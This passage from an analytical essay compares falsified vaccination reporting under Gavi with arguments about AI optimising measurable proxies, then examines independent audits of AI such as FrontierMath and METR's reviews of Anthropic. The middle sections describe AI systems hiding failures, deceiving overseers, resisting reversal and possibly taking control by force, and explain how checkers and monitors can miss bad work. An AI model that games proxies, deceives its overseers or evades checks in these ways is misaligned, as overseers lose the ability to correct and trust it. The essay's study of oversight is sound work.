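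Reporting may simply have got worse, and the researchers wrote about the causes, "We don't really know." Together, the three findings suggest that ministries' figures became more complete and consistent, but with little sign that they moved closer to the survey results.

### The end of American funding

American support for the surveys ended in February 2025, according to The DHS Program. *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026) reports that the Trump administration cancelled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, which ran the programme. The contract was to run from 2024 to 2029. Its cancellation was part of a larger cut that ended nearly half of the multi-year awards made by the US Agency for International Development (USAID).

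Abdel Ghany (2026) told a committee of the British parliament, in *Written evidence*, that about 60 planned surveys were affected, including surveys under way in 25 countries. PRB, an American organisation that studies population, reports in *DHS Meeting Report* (2025) that some teams had finished their interviews but not the work that follows, and others had reports and data ready for release. The programme's website stayed online, but for several months ICF added no new data and researchers could not request access for new projects.

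In July 2025 the Gates Foundation gave ICF an emergency grant of $39 million, which runs until June 2028, and Bloomberg Philanthropies added $4 million. The two grants provide about $15 million a year, less than a third of the $47 million a year in the cancelled contract. This comparison excludes money for particular surveys from governments and other donors, such as the World Bank and UNICEF. Countries that had never relied on American money for their surveys continued them without interruption, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program* (2026).

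By May 2026 ICF had 15 surveys under way and had released six new datasets in six months. It was also developing AI tools to process survey data and draft reports. In a test, one tool drafted a 16-chapter report on Lesotho that was 86% accurate compared with the published one. Such tools could shorten the time between interviews and results, but surveys would still need money to send interviewers to homes.

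According to Abdel Ghany, the programme has also stopped training and technical support for national statistics offices, research on survey methods, and data collection outside the fewer than 15 priority countries covered by the emergency money. ICF has paused its revision of the core questionnaire. Jerving reports that some governments have delayed their surveys, and that others have stopped contacting ICF now that USAID staff no longer discuss the next survey with them.

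As of late 2026, nobody had secured money for the programme beyond June 2028. A United Nations task force plans to report on long-term solutions in March 2027. One possibility is that the UN Statistical Commission, a yearly meeting of national chief statisticians, sets the standards and countries pay more of the cost. Funmilola OlaOlorun of the University of Ibadan told the May 2026 meeting that Nigeria could no longer rely on donors for its surveys.

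Either source of money affects the independence of the surveys. The Gates Foundation, now the programme's largest donor, has long funded Gavi, whose results the surveys help to check. If governments pay instead, they will decide whether and when to hold surveys that measure their own performance. A finance ministry short of money can easily put off a survey, and has a further reason to do so if it expects an embarrassing result. National statistics offices already carried out the interviews under the American contract, but governments could not save their own money by cancelling them.

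### Estimates that rest on an old survey

WHO and UNICEF received only 18 new national surveys for the estimates they published in July 2026, down from 50 in 2024 and an average of 33 a year from 2015 to 2019. The average is the fairer comparison because 50 was unusually high, and 18 is 45% below that average. If 100 countries shared the surveys equally, each would have one every three years at the old rate and every five and a half years at the new one. The loss of American money may not explain the whole fall, because the count includes surveys by UNICEF and others.

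If a government starts to exaggerate its coverage, longer gaps between surveys allow more years to pass before a survey can correct the estimate. Longer gaps can also penalise a government that improves its records after a survey has contradicted them.

Suppose the 2021 report was 88% and a survey found 68%. The ministry then removes false marks from its clinics' counts, and its reports fall by 6 points a year until they reach an accurate 70% in 2024. WHO and UNICEF still subtract the 20-point gap from 2021, so their estimate for 2024 is 50%. Coverage appears to have fallen by 18 points when it has risen by 2. The agencies' staff can override the calculation if the ministry persuades them, but without a new survey the ministry has little evidence except its own records.

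Fewer surveys also make errors in the estimated number of infants harder to find, because the United Nations population figures that WHO and UNICEF use to check that number depend partly on the DHS. PRB reports that in the least developed countries, the DHS supplied 24% of the data on birth rates for the UN's 2024 population estimates and 57% of the data on deaths before age five.

Household surveys became scarce just as aid for vaccination fell. A survey of children aged 12 to 23 months in 2026 would measure doses due in about 2025, the year the United States cut its aid. WHO and UNICEF warned that their 2026 estimates did not yet show the full impact of the cuts to health aid. Without surveys, they would have to detect any fall in coverage from the reports of clinics that had lost money and staff.

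### Sudan's rise in 2025

The largest rise in the new estimates was in Sudan, which has been at war since April 2023. DTP3 coverage there rose from 39% in 2024 to 71% in 2025, and first-dose coverage rose from 48% to 83%. Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) describes Sudan's progress as the greatest in the world.

The estimate is the government's own figure. WHO and UNICEF's *Sudan* (2026), a profile of the country's data, gives it the agencies' lowest confidence grade because it did not match coverage recalculated with the United Nations' number of infants. No survey covers the five most recent years of births, and the agencies recommend a good one "when the situation permits". The last survey they list is from 2014 and measured infants born in 2013.

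| Year | Government's DTP3 figure | Survey | WHO/UNICEF estimate | Grade (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 93% | 74% | 93% | 2 |
| 2015 | 93% | none | 93% | 3 |
| 2021 | 84% | none | 84% | 2 |
| 2022 | 84% | none | 84% | 1 |
| 2023 | 51% | none | 51% | 2 |
| 2024 | 39% | none | 39% | 2 |
| 2025 | 71% | none | 71% | 1 |

The 2014 survey was 19 points below the report for 2013 but did not lower that year's estimate. Interviewers saw documents for only 44% of the children. WHO and UNICEF's *Sudan* (2024), an earlier edition of the profile, shows that the agencies adjusted the survey result for mothers' memory. Cards showed a first dose for 44% and a third for 43%, and 85% had a first dose by card or memory. The adjusted figure is 43 + (85 − 44) × (43 ÷ 44), or 83%. That is exactly 10 points below the report, so the agencies counted the survey as support and kept the estimate at 93%.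 They noted their concern that less than half of the evidence came from documents. The survey then helped the 2015 estimate get the highest grade.

Because there has been no later survey, the estimates have changed whenever the reports did. In 2024 the agencies had no accepted figure for 2022, so they drew a straight line between 2021 and 2023, which lowered their 2022 estimate from 84% to 68%. By 2026 they had a government figure of 84% and raised the estimate to match it.

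Part of the 2025 rise is probably real. WHO and UNICEF attributed the rise to several factors, including better access, restored vaccine supplies and a large emergency plan. *Against the odds, bringing life-saving vaccines back to Sudan’s children* (Sule, 2026), a UNICEF article, describes deliveries across the border from Chad and mobile teams that vaccinated children where clinics had closed. Coverage was also well above 71% before the war, so the programme was regaining coverage it had lost. But the health ministry led the emergency plan with support from Gavi, WHO and UNICEF, so WHO and UNICEF had helped to run the programme whose coverage they assessed.

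Some of the rise could come from changes in reporting or from recording errors. The agencies list "stronger monitoring systems" among its causes, and a clinic that starts sending reports again adds to the national total even if it never stopped vaccinating. If that happened, coverage in 2024 was higher than 39% and the true rise was smaller. A catch-up programme was also vaccinating children aged one to four in 2025. WHO and UNICEF say it also reached some infants, but if staff recorded older children's doses as infants' doses, the infant count would be too high.

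Reports from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) show that the recovery was at best uneven. More than two and a half years into the war, in a statement about measles in the western region of Darfur, MSF was still calling on the health ministry to resume routine vaccination. In April 2026, MSF (2026) wrote that the war had dismantled vaccination programmes and that its teams had treated at least 13,000 measles cases in Darfur in four months. These outbreaks do not disprove a rise in coverage in 2025, because measles also spreads among children who missed their vaccine in earlier years. But a national figure of 71% would require high coverage wherever routine vaccination continued. If a fifth of Sudan's infants lived where it had stopped, coverage among the rest would have to be 89%.

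Sudan's figure also affects the totals. The number of children worldwide without a first dose of DTP fell by nearly 750,000 in 2025. Sudan has more than a million infants, so a 35-point rise in first-dose coverage there means at least 350,000 fewer such children, nearly half of the worldwide fall. Gavi reported that average DTP3 coverage rose by 5 points in 12 fragile and conflict-affected countries, including Sudan. Seven of the 12 improved, Sudan by 32 points and the others by 4 points at most. The unweighted average for the 11 countries other than Sudan fell by about 0.7 points.

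### The estimates from IHME

IHME, where Lim and Murray carried out the 2008 study, publishes the main alternative to the WHO/UNICEF estimates. Its statistical models cover all countries together, whereas WHO and UNICEF do not use data from one country to fill gaps in another. The 2008 study's figures were typically about 5 points lower than WHO and UNICEF's.

Both sets of estimates show too little progress towards the 2030 vaccination targets. In June 2025 IHME (2025) warned that the world would miss them without "transformational improvements in equity". It forecast that DTP3 coverage could reach the 90% global target only in an optimistic scenario. A year later WHO and UNICEF put DTP3 coverage at 85% and wrote that the world was further off track on reducing the number of children with no vaccines.

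This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two teams had collected their own data. Both start from the same government reports and household surveys and differ mainly in how they combine them. Gavi also helps pay for the WHO/UNICEF estimates and, with the Gates Foundation, paid for IHME's 2025 study.

A statistical model can still produce figures when surveys stop, but it has to assume that the old relationship between reports and surveys holds. In Sudan's 2014 survey, coverage was about four-fifths of the reported figure. If that ratio had still applied, coverage would have risen from 31% in 2024 to 56% in 2025, a rise of 25 points instead of the reported 32. But the ratio predates the war, which has closed clinics and displaced the families they served. A model can allow for such changes by widening its uncertainty range, but a wider range makes it harder to tell whether a particular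 rise happened.

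## The argument that AI will pull measures away from real goods

Gavi paid for each child reported as vaccinated, and the reported numbers rose faster than actual vaccinations. Some AI researchers expect similar gaps between measures and real outcomes to open in business, policing and government as AI systems take over more of the work, and they expect that people will eventually be unable to close them. The vaccination case offers some evidence on this because the payments, the reported numbers and the independent household surveys are well documented.

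### Christiano's first scenario

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, set out the argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from those that are hard to measure. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which work. Helping Bob decide whether a vote for Alice would bring about the society he wants is harder, because trial and error cannot give the answer. Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing reported crime and preventing crime.

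Institutions already favour what they can measure, and Christiano expects machine learning to strengthen this tendency. A learning system can test a huge number of strategies against a score, while progress on goals without a score depends on people understanding what they are doing. Over time, systems that pursue scores would shape society more than human deliberation does.

People would try to direct these systems with proxies for what they care about. A police force might set targets for reducing complaints and raising people's reported sense of security. Better policing would achieve both at first. Christiano expects that the systems would eventually meet the targets by hiding police failures and suppressing complaints.

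He thinks people could deal with this "for a while" by noticing each problem, improving the proxy and banning particular abuses. Gavi's new payment rules were a repair of this kind. These repairs stop working once the systems are too complex for people to see what needs fixing. People would then have to give that job to AI as well, and the AI would learn it by trial and error against another measurable target.

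Something similar happened with Gavi's Data Quality Audit, without any AI. A ministry could raise its score by improving its filing, so the audit became a second proxy that could also differ from what it was meant to measure.

In the last stage of the scenario, the AI systems' combined pursuit of simple goals works against any large attempt to fix the problem, and countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People would really be getting richer for a while, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. Christiano said on the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because AI systems would by then be doing nearly everything in the world and would not want the changes reversed.

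The essay describes what happens if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its users want. In a reply to readers, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would succeed well enough to avoid catastrophe. He also thought that if they failed, they might have only a short time to act, and that AI systems might take control by force perhaps a year or so after things went wrong.

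### Accurate figures that stop mattering

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if every figure were accurate and no AI system disobeyed its instructions. They claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, both because people deliberately steer them by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to educate them and to avoid provoking a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

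Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) has therefore usually meant that households were better off. If AI did most of the work, wages would shrink and so would households' share of spending. Suppose GDP doubles from 100 to 200 while household spending falls from 70 to 60. Statisticians would correctly report growth of 100%, but households would be 14% worse off. The rest of the output might go to building computing infrastructure for AI.

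When clinics over-report vaccinations, they record doses they did not give. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about a failure at a later step, equivalent to a clinic giving every dose it reported but using a vaccine that no longer protected anyone.

A government could tax the profits from AI and share them out, but if it relies on that revenue, it depends less on its citizens, much as states with large oil revenues depend less on their taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Officials could still review automated decisions, though they might use more AI to do so.

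They want researchers to measure how much influence people are losing, but admit that this is difficult because there is often no outside reference point. Their suggested indicators include the share of GDP produced by AI, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. Some of these could fail as DTP3 reports did. A government judged on the complexity of its laws could pass short ones and leave the details to an AI system.

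*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled for a decade, institutions would have more time to notice a gap and respond to it.

### The case that Gavi's correction counts against the scenario

Every early step of Christiano's scenario happened in Gavi's Immunisation Services Support programme. Gavi paid per child reported as vaccinated, a proxy for children actually vaccinated, and the two numbers diverged. Researchers found the gap using household surveys that other donors had funded for other purposes. Gavi suspended payments and later changed its rules, and some governments lowered their official figures. The surveys also showed that coverage had risen, and much of that rise was probably due to Gavi.

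The payments therefore inflated reported coverage without visibly reducing actual vaccination. A statistician would expect some exaggeration in any rewarded proxy. If a score is the sum of real performance and unrelated error, choosing the highest scorers also tends to choose those with large errors in their favor. If performance and error vary equally across districts, a district that scores 10 points above average really is better, but on average by only 5 points. Christiano's scenario is worse, because pushing the score up eventually makes the real good decline.

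Several things probably kept the vaccination programme from reaching that point. Gavi's payments were a small part of ministries' budgets, nurses had other reasons to vaccinate children, and parents brought their children for the vaccine itself. The payments probably added only a few percentage points to reported coverage in Africa.

Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, expected AI systems that learn by trial and error to be similarly manageable. A system told to reduce crime might make the crime report form longer so that fewer victims complete it, but people would quickly notice. Hobson thought they would have to patch the system many times before it found a method they did not notice, and that any remaining mismatch between its goals and theirs would be moderate. He was assuming AI not much better than that of 2019.

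As Hobson's example shows, repeated patching also leaves behind the tricks that are hardest to detect, because each patch removes only the tricks people noticed. False vaccination cards, like those in Jigawa, are harder to catch than false tally marks.

### The case that it does not

Gavi's success is consistent with Christiano's argument, because he expects early repairs to work. It is evidence against the cruder claim that a rewarded measure will drift away from the good it is meant to track without anyone noticing. People who hold either view would have predicted roughly what happened up to 2014.

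The correction was also slow. The study by Lim and colleagues came eight years after Gavi's launch and about six years after the first rewards. Much of this delay came from the institutions rather than the difficulty of measuring, since Gavi kept paying for five years after Murray and colleagues' warning in 2003. If Christiano is right that the time to act might be as short as a year, a correction this slow would come too late.

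It was also partial, since reports and surveys still disagreed widely years later in many of the countries eligible for Gavi's support. The United States then stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys, which shows that a check can disappear for lack of money even when it is cheap and still feasible.

Vaccination is also unusually easy to check. An interviewer with a few weeks' training can check it at a family's door without understanding immunology, and the clinic cannot easily control what she sees. Even so, survey results are often off by several percentage points. Christiano is mainly worried about goods that such a visit cannot check, such as whether a new law has made a country fairer or whether a scientific theory is sound.

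Gavi could also stop paying. It held the money, and the governments that had over-reported could not prevent the suspension. Christiano's later stages assume that AI systems run so much of the economy that nobody has that kind of control.

Another reason not to generalise from one success is that researchers know about Gavi's problem because household surveys existed. A rewarded measure with no independent counterpart can drift just as far with no second figure to reveal it, so judging from known cases overstates how often people discover the problem.

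### The view that institutions can adapt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by what AI can do. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They want many kinds of defence against AI risks, with alignment as only one of them, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

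Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. Some technologists predict that AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics answer that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues take that answer as their starting point and ask how drug testing could become faster, including by removing barriers to testing in computer simulations. A clinical trial checks a drug roughly as a household survey checks a coverage report, by looking at patients instead of relying on the manufacturer's word. Faster trials would shorten the kind of delay that let Gavi overpay. But simulations could weaken the outside check if the manufacturer built them and nobody compared them with real patients.

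Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a case in which such a comparison worked. Epic, which makes hospital records software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. As with vaccination, outsiders could check the claim against a fairly simple fact, since doctors eventually learn which patients had sepsis.

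Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. They take this gap as a reason to doubt forecasts of explosive progress based on verifiable tasks. The gap is also close to Christiano's first premise, that AI will advance faster on what people can measure. It supports Kapoor and colleagues' view as long as experts still do the open-ended work and can judge it, but it supports Christiano's if companies hand that work to AI anyway because it is cheaper.

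Their essay announces a new research organisation, so it contains more plans than results. Evidence that institutions reform quickly enough has to come from cases such as Gavi's, where reform took six to fourteen years, depending on which change one counts.

### Checking work that people cannot judge

Both sides could agree on nearly everything that happened with Gavi and still disagree about AI, because they differ on whether independent measurement will stay possible and cheap once AI does much of the work and the checking.

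Statistics supports the optimists on the cost of checking AI's work, because a random sample's margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the whole. If 20% of an AI system's finished tasks are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will find that share to within about 2.5 points, whether the system has finished a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million. Sampling works less well for rare disasters. If one task in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none.

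A larger sample does not help if the checkers cannot recognise a bad result:

**share of tasks found to be bad = share that are bad × chance that a checker recognises a bad one**

Three invented cases show how this could mislead an organisation that rewards a system for passing its checks:

| | Share of tasks that are bad | Chance a checker recognises a bad task | Share found to be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
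| Simple work | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| Harder work | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Harder work by a system trained to pass the check | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The work in the last row is twice as bad as the work in the first, but it looks more than four times better. A survey interviewer belongs near the first row because checking a card for three dates takes little skill, though false cards place her further down.

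In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said the most likely danger was a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. Most potential checkers would then be in the last row. In the second part of his 2019 essay, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, he argued that a checker needs to know or understand something the system does not. Once the systems are more sophisticated than people, the checkers have to be AI too.

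AI checkers could make independent measurement cheaper and better. Two checkers that each miss one bad task in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are unrelated. But if both learned from the same data, they may miss the same tasks, in which case the second adds little. Gavi's auditors had this problem when they considered comparing tally sheets with vaccine ledgers, because the same clinic staff filled in both.

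Christiano was fairly hopeful about AI checkers in the medium term. He thought that a system planning to deceive its overseers would usually leave hints that a weaker AI could recognise, and that this safeguard would fail only quite late. Another reply to his essay suggested that people could use AI to strengthen their own reasoning and so become better at judging its work.

In another reply, Carl Shulman doubted that a halfway state would last. He argued that people with AI they could largely trust would use it to undo manipulation, while people who could no longer do so would go on to lose nearly all control. If he is right, the half-corrected vaccination figures, which have persisted for more than a decade, are a poor model for the effects of AI. The outcome would depend on whether trustworthy AI checkers became available before people lost the ability to make changes.

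*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can work out in advance how much optimisation will break a proxy, and proposes limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. If that is correct, a run of successful repairs is little guide to when repairs will stop working. People may still be able to detect a break soon after it happens, as they did in Gavi's case by using household surveys.

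### Observations that would favour each side

Some evidence could separate the two views before the late stages of Christiano's scenario:

| What to observe | Favours the view that institutions adapt | Favours Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between a rewarded measure and an independent one after researchers expose it | It shrinks and stays small | It persists, or a new gap opens elsewhere |
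| Time between the start of a reward and the exposure of its faults | It shortens from one case to the next | It stays at several years while AI changes within months |
| Work approved by AI checkers, sampled and judged again by people without AI | People usually agree with the AI checkers | People often disagree, or can no longer judge |
| AI systems that an outside check has found to be failing | Organisations withdraw or change them | Organisations keep them because they have no alternative |

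Household spending could provide a similar test of Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Its share of US GDP has been fairly stable, so a long fall in that share while GDP grew quickly would support the scenario.

The first row is hard to interpret because a gap can also shrink when the independent measure becomes less accurate. If clinics began to falsify vaccination cards, for example, the correction would seem to have worked. Researchers would need another measure that nobody had a reason to manipulate, such as blood tests for tetanus antibodies.

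The vaccination evidence on that row is mixed. Poor records account for most of the gap between reports and surveys, so the part that payment caused is the better test. Dolan and MacNeil found that after 2008 the DTP3 gap was about the same as the gap for other vaccines. That is consistent with a successful correction, but also with a payment effect that had always been too small for their method to detect.

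Asking people to judge a sample again is probably the most useful of these tests, since it could reveal trouble while organisations still had time to respond. But it needs people who can do the work themselves. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, even before it does. If they are right, the number of people able to carry out the test would fall before anyone knew its result.

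## Independent audit of AI systems

A vaccination auditor can recount a clinic's tally sheets, or visit homes and ask which children received their doses. Similarly, an AI auditor can check a company's logs or rerun its tests, or can measure what happened to the people the system was meant to help. Gavi's auditors could not detect doses that a nurse had recorded but never given. Rerunning a test has a similar weakness, because it can confirm a score without showing whether the AI helps anyone.

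Household surveys worked as a check on reported vaccination coverage because interviewers gained nothing from the result, statisticians chose the homes, families supplied the evidence, and researchers could obtain the data. Few outside checks on AI have all four features.

### Rerunning a mathematics test

In December 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its new model o3 had solved 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested the released model and on 18 April 2025 published a score of about 10%, as Gülen (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*.

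If OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in late 2024, its 25% score means about 45 correct answers. Epoch AI's score on a newer set of 290 problems means about 29. Luck alone would almost never produce a gap that large, but the two organisations had tested different versions of o3. According to a news report on the BusinessGhana site, the ARC Prize Foundation found that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested before the release. An OpenAI employee said that the company had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. OpenAI's December chart had also shown a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, though the company publicised the 25%.

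The 25% score was probably accurate, but it was for a model that customers could not buy. Epoch AI's test was useful because it measured the model on sale.

Epoch AI was not fully independent of OpenAI. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it acknowledged that OpenAI had paid for the test and commissioned its 300 core problems, and that it had not explained this clearly enough. Epoch AI also discloses that OpenAI has exclusive access to some of the problems. To its credit, Epoch AI still published a result that embarrassed its funder, but one case is weak evidence of what other institutes would do.

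Unlike a household survey, which samples new homes each time, a benchmark such as FrontierMath gives every model mostly the same problems. If interviewers returned to the same 300 families every year, clinics would soon learn which children to vaccinate. Epoch AI keeps all but 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems private for this reason, but testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers requires sending the problems there.

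### Work that a client would accept

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. The researchers, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and from Scale AI, which sells training data to AI companies, gave the agents the same instructions and files the freelancers had received. Human judges compared each result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

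In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on about six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. By November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its own model, Claude Fable 5.2. With 240 projects, the margin of error on that score is about 6 points either way. The researchers chose the projects, kept most of them private and gave every model the same ones, but their judges stood in for the clients, who might have wanted something else.

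*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced AI's effects from writing software to releasing it, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It used a matched event study, which pairs each person who starts using a tool with similar people who have not and compares how their work changes. In this comparison, tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. Adding agents that work interactively with a programmer brought the total rise to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

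The gains were much smaller for finished software:

| What the researchers measured | Change with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| New apps in four marketplaces | Moderate increase |
| Total use of apps | No increase |

Quartz (2026), in a news report on the study, said that lines of code rose 741% with the latest tools, while releases rose 20%. A company that judged its AI by lines of code would consider it a great success, though its customers might notice no difference. This could happen without anyone falsifying a count, because the developers did write the code, whereas some of the doses in Gavi's reports were never given.

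Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and release it, so faster writing helps only until the other steps hold it up. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard economic model with that elasticity, and with equal weight on the two kinds of work:

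**output = (½ × AI work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)**

If AI work and human work both start at 1, and AI work rises by 180% to 2.8 while human work stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI work would raise it by only 26%. The calculation assumes equal weights, but it shows how a near-tripling of code could increase releases by about as much as the researchers found.

The study has weaknesses as an audit. Matching cannot remove every difference between developers, and a programmer may start using an AI tool just as a busy project begins, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. Total app use also responds slowly, since people have limited time for apps and may take months to find new ones. According to Quartz, the researchers combined public data with internal records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells its own AI coding tool. The result is not very favourable to Microsoft,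 but other researchers would need similar access to repeat the study.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some dangers of AI cannot be measured by surveying its users. To assess the risk that a model might one day act against its developers' wishes on a large scale, an auditor has to examine the model and the company before any harm occurs. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, did this at Anthropic twice in the autumn of 2026.

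Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

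The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

For the larger study, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main measurement, which is that scores on an index of AI benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from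 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR thought AI had caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%.

METR had much better access for this study than for its October review, but it could publish less of what it learned:

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | About 15 interviews, and internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and AI use |
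| Anthropic's control over publication | Could veto the review or redact it | Could redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms, some key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry, and METR was still free to give its overall conclusions and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. But nobody outside can redo the analysis, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. In the vaccination case, Lim and colleagues could calculate coverage themselves from each child's record in 225 surveys, and Roll-Hansen and colleagues could then look for mistakes in their method.

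Ajeya Cotra of METR had warned about this in September. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that outsiders should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and reach their own view. Publishing the evidence lets companies copy one another's safety methods, lets other scientists take part, and makes it harder for a company to hide a weak investigation by a friendly evaluator. Cotra accepted that some secrecy is unavoidable. One way to reduce the harm would be to show officials the full evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress ask for the complete report, by subpoena if necessary.

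Anthropic also influenced what METR could measure. Partway through the study, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. A survey interviewer, by contrast, does not need the clinic's permission to ask a mother about a particular vaccine.

The reviews still put pressure on the company. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November study, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, so the filing does not show that METR's review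 changed the company's mind.

### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court had ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and sent the readings to the state regulator. An auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

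Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and assigned 233 of them at random to the new system. The other 240 continued to hire their own auditors. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
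- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund;
- engineers from independent institutions measured pollution again at a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor's visit;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Engineers also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they were accurate.

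Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly where the plant was not paying them, so bad equipment or poor training is unlikely to explain the false reports. Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had apparently expected a truthful report to lead to penalties.

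The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment would probably do little if auditors still depended on the plants for their fees, and central payment would do little if nobody checked the readings. The auditors were also measuring smoke, which an engineer with a probe could measure again, but there is no equally definite way to check an auditor's judgment that an AI model is safe.

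The old system in Gujarat resembles current AI audits, in which companies largely choose their own evaluators. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November study, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. According to its list of updates, METR raised funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it does not need a fee from any one company. It does need access, which a company can withdraw, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

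*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay points out that METR has few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR also shares an office building with employees of AI companies, and some of its staff have close friends at those companies. An accountant with such ties to a client would usually have to decline the audit.

Gyges is right about authority, since Anthropic decides who enters its offices. The argument about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR will conclude, because METR said publicly in November that the company had removed most of the best evidence and that its July models had plausibly already crossed its own early-warning threshold. But readers can't tell how much stronger the criticism would have been without those ties. In Gujarat the researchers could measure the auditors' bias because engineers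 had repeated the readings. Nobody has yet done the equivalent for AI, which would mean having two separately funded evaluators examine the same model without consulting each other.

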